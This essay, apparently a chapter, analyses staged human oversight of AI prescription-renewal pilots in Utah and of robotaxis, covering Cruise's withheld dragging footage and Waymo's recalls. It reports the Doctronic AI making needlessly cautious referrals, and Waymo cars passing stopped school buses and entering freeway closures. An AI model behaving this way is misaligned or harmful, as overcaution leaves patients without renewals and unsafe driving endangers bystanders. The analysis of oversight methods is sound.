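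In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promised not to penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, or to penalise the doctors whose names appear on them. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, and either side can end it at any time. A state can't waive federal law, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

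Patients keep their right to sue. Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This gives Nolla a good reason to prevent mistakes, but less reason to prevent harm that nobody traces back to a prescription. Doctronic must cover any claims against the state that arise from its pilot, so the officials who decide when to loosen its review carry little of the financial risk.

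### What the systems may prescribe

A Doctronic user proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription network for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. It can renew any of 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. It must refer a case to a doctor if the records conflict, the case falls outside medical guidelines or the answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

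Nolla treats adults with mild to moderate acne, who fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that prices start at $4.99 a month. The AI prescribes only treatments that go on the skin. The company's clinicians handle any other drug, and take over if a patient doesn't improve, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

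| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before the patient gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every referral and side effect |
| Conditions for moving on | Several measures, including agreement with doctors, but no pass mark in the agreement | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

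Nolla's first stage must also last at least four weeks, and its second at least eight. A third Utah pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with doctors over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

### What a clean record proves

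Suppose Nolla's first 100 patients have no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a system that makes rare errors will often get through 100 cases without one. If each case independently has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

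The bound is about 3% after 100 clean cases and about 0.6% after 500, so even then the system could still be making up to 60 serious errors per 10,000 patients. A system that makes one serious error per 1,000 patients has a 61% chance of getting through 500 cases without one. Nolla would need about 30,000 clean cases to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

That may be good enough for acne creams. Most of their side effects are mild, such as dry or irritated skin, and patients can notice them and stop using the cream. Doctors also have decades of experience with these drugs, which is better evidence of their safety than 500 cases could be. The bigger worry is probably that the system could mistake a more serious condition for acne.

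Doctronic's list is much riskier. It has no injectable drugs, but it includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in some patients. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about 0.24%, or 24 per 10,000 patients, which is a lot if the errors are haemorrhages.

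The 0.24% is also an average over 192 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug and all the drugs were equally popular, each drug would have only six or seven patients. Taken alone, six cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. That figure is too pessimistic because the software asks similar questions about every drug, so success with one is some evidence about the others. But a fault that affects only people on flecainide could easily go unnoticed. Such a fault is less likely to be missed among Nolla's patients, who all have the same condition and use a short list of treatments.

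The formula also assumes that somebody would notice the errors. Harm from a 90-day renewal may appear after the reviewers have moved on. While doctors approve every prescription in advance, a lack of injuries shows that the AI and the doctors are safe together, but it is weak evidence about the AI alone. The rate at which doctors agree with the AI is more informative at that stage, but it is imprecise in a small sample. If doctors disagree with five of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, which just meets the target, the true disagreement rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

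Later sampling won't find rare errors quickly either. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them was seriously wrong each month, a 10% sample would include a wrong one about once every ten months. The rule that doctors review every reported side effect is therefore more useful than the sample, as long as patients report them.

### Doctronic's results so far

Doctronic has published results from its first five months, which Fierce Healthcare summarised in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the remaining 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought 31%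 of its clinical referrals were overly cautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would question about 65 of these renewals, and no doctor would support about 22 of them. The AI would refer the other 280 requests, up to 87 of them needlessly.

The 97% figure is higher than the 91% partly because of how Doctronic counted. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Second doctors would presumably have questioned some of the approved renewals if they had checked those too. The choice of figure matters because only 97% would meet Nolla's target of 95%, though neither would meet Legion's.

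The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated the system's disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security team found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and said hard limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

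Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which referrals were overly cautious. This would help some patients, but some of the extra approvals may be wrong, which is the same trade-off as loosening a chatbot's filter. It would also weaken the evidence from earlier cases, since they tested a more cautious system.

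### The dispute over the stages

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service launched in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The state's medical licensing board learned of the service only after it had launched. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the service to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a chance to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who miss these reviews may stay on a poor treatment for years.

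The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but not to the objection about the later stages, when renewals will no longer wait for a doctor's approval.

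Other critics focused on those stages. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote that agreement rates alone can't establish that the tool is safe to use independently across real patient populations. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board's call for suspension. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, was more favourable, and considered the safeguards meaningful and the problems of cost and doctor shortages real, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

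Those problems are a large part of the case for the pilots. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and some have no providers at all. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. Running out of a blood thinner, for example, can raise the risk of a stroke, so a needless referral isn't always safe.

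Doctronic also argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Both it and the board may be right, since the board describes what should happen at a refill and Doctronic describes what often happens. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could be worse than a careful doctor but better than a busy one who only glances at a chart. Comparing the AI with ordinary renewals would help show whether it improves on usual practice, but Doctronic's published results compare it only with doctors who knew they were reviewing it.

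Asking patients questions also has limits. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the software can't (Drug Topics, 2026). In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the health records held by a patient's regular doctor, and compared that access with the information clinicians usually have when renewing a prescription.

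There is still little evidence from patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce that repeat use was "off the charts" but gave no number. The state has heard anecdotes about how convenient it is that the service works at night and in several languages, but says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic plans to survey patients only in the third stage.

So far, Utah has moved more slowly than its critics feared. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months. Fierce reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, while the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. If this is a change of plan rather than a mistake, doctors would review about 100 of the next 1,000 patients. Even if they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that stage would be near 3% instead of 0.3%.

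The board has gained some influence since April. It now has a joint working group with the office, and KSL reports that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. Unlike Doctronic's plan, Nolla's has explicit targets and two doctors for each early case, but it could also reach its second stage after only four weeks. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Those tests should have caught many common faults, but they can't show how real patients will answer the questions or use the creams.

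By October, Utah had four medical AI pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona and says Texas and Wyoming have waiver programmes like Utah's. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects that Arizona, Delaware and Texas may see similar disputes between agencies over who oversees such tools.

### Drug-safety alerts that doctors ignore

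The early stages protect patients only if the reviewing doctors pay attention, and research on drug-safety alerts gives reason to doubt that they will. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, but many of the warnings don't matter for the particular patient. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

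Many of those overrides were probably correct, but doctors who override most warnings may stop reading them, a medical version of the approval fatigue that programmers experience. Suppose that software issues 1,000 warnings, 20 of them important, and doctors override 900. Doctors who read each warning carefully could still heed all 20 important ones, while doctors who override out of habit would miss about 18 of them.

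Making important warnings stand out seems to help. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings at the hospital whose software ranked warnings by severity, and 10% at the one that showed them all the same way. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the earlier experiments on false alarms.

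Doctronic's referrals should hold doctors' attention better than these alerts, since doctors thought 69% of the clinical referrals were justified. Doctors are more likely to lose attention when they review the renewals that the AI recommends, because nearly all of them are fine and errors will become rarer as the AI improves. Pharmacists have a similar problem, because Doctronic labels every renewal as coming from an AI, so the label can't help them pick out the wrong ones.

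A high agreement rate could therefore mean that the AI is usually right or that the doctors have stopped checking. Utah could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong renewals to the doctors' queue, without sending them to a pharmacy. Anthropic did something similar when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' approval prompts. If doctors caught only half of the planted errors, an agreement rate of 97% would be consistent with a true error rate of about 6%.

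## Robotaxis: how Cruise lost its permit and Waymo expanded

Utah can make a patient wait while a doctor checks a prescription, but a driverless car has to act before anyone can review its decision. Regulators therefore rely on permits, crash reports and what companies tell them. In the summer of 2023, Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, were both running driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise lost its permit that October and never resumed its driverless service. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, although California barred it from freeways in November 2026.

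### What the Cruise car did

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and ran over her before it stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath. It moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV concluded that this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

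The car pulled over as a safeguard. California requires a driverless car to bring itself to a low-risk stop when something goes wrong, and after a minor collision, leaving the lane is usually safer than blocking it. But the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and did not detect the person underneath the car. Cruise later told the DMV that its remote staff gave the car no input until after the second stop.

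After a crash, a car that stays put may block traffic or get hit from behind, but one that moves may kill a person trapped underneath. Under the earlier rule for comparing two errors, the car should have stayed put unless there was almost no chance that anyone was underneath. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

### What officials were told

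GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) published the report. According to it, an engineering director wrote in the company's emergency chat at 3:45 the morning after the crash that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials later that day, and some of them took part in the briefings.

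Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Before the DMV meeting, staff prepared answers to 11 likely questions and wrote talking points that didn't mention the dragging.

The DMV officials remember a video that ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting said Cruise had shown the full video, and an examination of the presenter's computer didn't establish who was right. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full version, but a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing the end. It considered the dispute "really beside the point", because nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

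The evidence about Cruise's intentions is mixed. The company sent the full video to the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within hours of their meeting. Employees also said they had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. But one employee recalled hearing that a colleague had come out of the DMV meeting saying "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

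Cruise was less open with journalists. Executives became fixated on correcting early news reports, which blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. They showed reporters a video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman, and they didn't correct the public account after learning that the car had dragged her.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, adds that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

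### Did Cruise lose its permit for the crash or the silence?

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October on two grounds. It said the cars weren't safe for public use, because the pullover suggested that they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was hurt. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving the pullover out of its account.

The collision alone evidently didn't prompt the DMV to suspend Cruise's permits, since the DMV learned about it the next morning and left the permits in place for three weeks. But it learned about the dragging and Cruise's silence at the same time, from another government agency, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more.

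After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet but let it keep operating. If Cruise had described the dragging to the DMV on 3 October, it might have got a similar restriction while it fixed the software. The injuries in October were much worse, though, so the DMV might have suspended Cruise anyway.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but the firm's assignment did not include judging whether the cars were safe. Some evidence suggests they weren't. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that people would probably have reported to the police. Cruise reported over five million miles of driving in total. If the true figure was close to five million, its cars had about eight such crashes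 per million miles, compared with 2.4 for human drivers in and around San Francisco.

This estimate is rough because Cruise didn't publish the detailed mileage needed for a proper comparison, and its cars drove mostly in the dense city centre, where crashes are more common. But it suggests that the DMV's first ground was more than a pretext.

Cruise's silence also made the safety problem harder to solve. The company could change the software so that the car stayed still, but the DMV relied partly on Cruise to tell it whether the change worked. Having just received an incomplete account, the DMV had good reason to want more proof than usual.

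### How Cruise closed

Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, ordered Cruise to explain why it had left out information, according to InsideEVs. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise by January 2024, Smart Cities Dive reported.

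Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company by November 2024. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted giving a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay another $500,000.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition. Teoh and colleagues write that the crash was enough to shut the programme down. That is probably too strong, since GM kept funding Cruise for 14 months after the crash and gave commercial reasons for stopping. But the crash and the way Cruise handled it kept the service from operating for most of those 14 months, and Waymo expanded during that time.

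### How Waymo won permission and riders

California permits robotaxis in steps. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a public service. The Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco.

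San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements first. When Cruise lost its permits, the city attorney again asked the commission to reverse the "unlimited expansion" of driverless cars (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Waymo kept its permission, and KQED noted at the time that the DMV's order applied only to Cruise.

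Waymo also sets its own stages for expansion, starting on closed courses and moving to limited tests on public roads. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. Across all its cities, weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

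Unlike other robotaxi companies, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in detail. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles, and outsiders need both to calculate a crash rate. Waymo is therefore the only company whose crash rate they can check. A company with a bad record has less reason to publish, so Waymo's results may not be typical of driverless cars.

### Waymo's crash record

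Waymo's own researchers published the first large comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one that covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had.

The IIHS study is more independent, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage data. The institute's researchers had to make the crash reports comparable, because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of all crashes to the police. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the remaining crashes, over about 50 million miles.

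In the newest figures, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had traveled 270 million miles without a driver by September. It estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

| Who measured | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
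| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Causing an injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | 270 million, to 2026 | Causing an injury | 82% | about 79–84% |
| Waymo | 221 million, to March 2026 | Causing serious injury or death | 94% | about 83–99% |

(The intervals for Waymo's figures are worked out from its published reductions and rates, and treat the human crash rate as exact.)

The last interval is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with Waymo's estimate of about 50 for human drivers. Deaths are even rarer. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have been in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in that study is very weak evidence about its fatality rate.

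Results also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. But the IIHS study found only three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict. That result was probably chance, since Waymo's much larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The size of the benefit depends a lot on which human crash rate Waymo is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo used a human rate of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in its figures to March 2026, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Waymo's own rate there was 0.70, which is 90% lower than the first figure but only 45% lower than the second.

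Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to account for them. The same correction would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.87 and the reduction to about 63%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy, whereas the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs.

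Waymo's method is fairer for judging cars that drive mostly downtown, but outsiders have to trust more of its modelling. Waymo's cars come out safer under either method, though the size of the advantage differs greatly, from "somewhat safer" to "ten times safer".

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that comparing driverless cars with the average human driver sets the bar far too low, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a car safe. Jonathan Adkins of GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, has the opposite complaint, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

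If a robotaxi replaces an ordinary trip, the right comparison is the average driver, including drunk drivers, because that is who would otherwise be on the road. A sober, careful driver is a better standard for judging whether an engineer could have prevented a particular crash, and for someone choosing between taking a robotaxi and driving carefully themselves.

Human drivers often have older cars than Waymo's, but this explains very little of the difference in injury claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

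Empty cars also explain part of Waymo's lower injury rate. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, so there were fewer people to hurt. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injuries, Waymo's rate was about 75% below the human rate. If the empty cars had carried passengers and caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 66%. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, unless the empty cars add enough traffic to cause extra crashes.

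### Cars that stop and ask

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, in some places blocking traffic. This was the opposite of the problem with the Cruise car, which had moved when it should have waited. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

The cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that they did so at more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that the staff couldn't answer them quickly.

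This safeguard causes almost no delay when one traffic light fails, but delays grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If cars send 30 requests a minute, few wait long, but if they send 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to be answered. A stopped car can also hold up the vehicles behind it, including ambulances.

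Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small. It decided to give the cars information about wider power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also decided to improve its emergency procedures and its training for fire and police crews.

Cars that send fewer requests to remote staff should block streets less often, but some of those requests presumably prevented mistakes. Waymo hasn't published how often its staff told a car at a dark traffic light to wait. If they almost always approved the requests, as programmers do with their coding agents, the checks mostly added delay.

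### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. According to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

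After the update, Austin's school district reported further cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, but Waymo declined. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. Bot Mutiny (2026) reported that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

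The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because Waymo was also driving much more. For example, if its cars had illegally passed 10 buses in 25 million miles before the update and 15 in 75 million miles after it, most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the rate would have halved. NHTSA hasn't published the counts needed to calculate the actual rate. Even so, cars that still pass stopped buses months after a recall need another fix.

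Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents when it filed the recall, so the crash comparisons wouldn't include them. A car can have an excellent crash record and still do something that could eventually kill a child. Passing a stopped school bus is also a mistake any parent can recognise, and the experiments on easy errors suggest that such mistakes damage trust more than a good average record repairs it.

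### The freeway ban

Waymo's freeway problems also involved few or no crashes. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video showed another Waymo car trying to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

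Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. It was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in the state over safety problems, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later in November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and one for cars that don't stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The recalls affected 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still developing the fix for closed lanes when it announced the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

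Waymo's crash statistics gave little warning of problems on freeways, because both its own comparisons and the IIHS study leave freeways out. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where cars travel at 65 mph and stopping in a lane can itself be dangerous. Permission to drive on freeways therefore needs its own evidence.

The DMV penalized Waymo less severely than Cruise. It barred Waymo only from the roads where the problem had occurred, and Waymo's city service continued. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. One reason for the lighter penalty may be that the DMV didn't accuse Waymo of hiding anything. But it's also true that nobody was hurt on the freeways, so we can't tell from these two cases how much leniency a company earns by being open.

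### Do people trust the cars because they have ridden in them?

The power cut and the school-bus recall do not seem to have deterred customers. Waymo's cars drove about 45 million miles in its four older markets in the first three months of 2026, almost as many as in the entire period covered by the IIHS study. This is evidence that people who chose to ride relied on the cars, though the cars were empty for some of those miles.

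The wider public is more doubtful. In a survey in early 2025, the motoring association AAA found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Surveys by the market research company J.D. Power have found much more confidence among people who have ridden in a robotaxi than among those who haven't.

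A ride probably wins some people over, but people who already trust robotaxis are also more likely to take one. Higher trust among riders therefore doesn't show that riding changed their minds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 residents trust robotaxis, and 60% of them take a ride, as do 5% of the other 800. Even if no one changes their mind, 75% of the 160 riders will trust the cars, compared with fewer than 10% of the 840 people who haven't ridden.

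Riders also differ from non-riders in where they live. Most Americans can't take a robotaxi, and residents of San Francisco or Phoenix may have grown used to the cars by seeing them every day. A company could measure the effect of riding by offering free rides to randomly chosen people and, months later, comparing their trust with that of people who didn't get the offer.

Even if riding raises trust, that trust may not match how safe the car is. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of a crash worth reporting to the police. A car ten times as dangerous would have about a 1 in 4,900 chance, and nearly every trip would still feel safe. After 100 such trips, a regular passenger would have only about a 2% chance of having been in a crash. Passengers can tell from riding whether the car brakes smoothly and finds the right door, but they need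 crash statistics to know whether it is safe.

Surveys of riders also leave out many of the people a robotaxi can hurt, such as the woman under the Cruise car and children getting off a school bus. People outside the car can't lower their risk by choosing another taxi company, so they depend on regulators to notice problems that satisfied riders don't see.
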